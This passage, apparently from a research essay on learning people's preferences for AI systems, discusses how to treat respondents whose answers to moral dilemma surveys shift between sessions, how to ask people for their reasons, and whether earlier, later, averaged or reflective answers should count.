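Keswani and colleagues likewise recommend giving recent choices more weight when people have legitimately changed their minds, and using noise-robust training when the variation is random. They add that this requires knowing why answers change, and that answers in a single data set may change for several reasons. One practical test is to fit each model to the first two sessions and see which best predicts the third. If people changed their minds lastingly between the first two sessions, a model that gives recent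 answers more weight should predict better, whereas if their answers shift around a stable average, a model that weights both sessions equally should do better. For one person, 60 answers are usually too few to separate models whose accuracy differs by a few points, so this test is also more useful for groups.

### Asking for reasons

Researchers can rarely tell from choices alone why someone changed her answer, and Keswani and colleagues argue that researchers also need data about people's reasons. The most direct method is to show a respondent two of her conflicting answers and ask whether she made a mistake, changed her mind, or found the case too close to decide.

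Such questions can also influence her. She may invent a change of mind to avoid admitting a mistake, or give more weight to a feature because it is easy to defend in words. A fluent explanation is also weak evidence of a real preference, as Wu's experiment with swapped replies illustrates.

A researcher can measure some of this influence by showing people a random half of their conflicting answers and repeating all the scenarios in a later session. If the answers people reviewed change more than the ones they didn't, the review affected them. She can also vary which of the two conflicting answers appears first. If people tend to endorse whichever one they see first, the review is influencing their choices. The review should come after the main survey so that it does not affect the answers used to estimate stability.

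### Which answer should count

Even a complete explanation of why someone's answers changed would not settle which answer a system should follow. For example, a respondent might give top priority to years of life in her first session and to children in her last.

The case for her earlier answers is that she gave them before she could tire of the task or the survey could influence her. But she also had the least practice then, and in the dilemma study, answers from the last two sessions agreed more closely than those from the first two.

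One reason to favor a respondent's later answers is that she may have thought about the question and changed her mind, in which case a system that follows her old view would override her current one. But an answer shouldn't be favored only because it came last, since her final answers may reflect boredom.

Averaging a respondent's answers from two sessions avoids favouring either session and works well when the differences are random. If she has really changed her mind, the average gives weight to a view she has rejected. It can also produce a compromise she never held, such as treating years and children as equally important when she clearly put years first on one day and children first on the other.

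A reflective answer is the one a respondent would endorse after seeing her conflicting choices and considering the reasons for each. It has the strongest claim to be her own judgement, and people may have more reason to trust a system that follows principles they accept. But it is expensive to obtain, the process of reflection can steer her, and her final answer may depend on the views she started with.

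For most surveys, averaging answers over several days is a sensible default, since only about a fifth of the variation in dilemma rating changes seemed to be lasting. Researchers should depart from this default when there is evidence of a lasting change, and should seek a reflective answer when the stakes justify the expense. If a respondent is still evenly divided after reflection, the model should record a tie, because choosing either answer would give it a preference she does not have. The people responsible for the policy can then decide how to break the tie.
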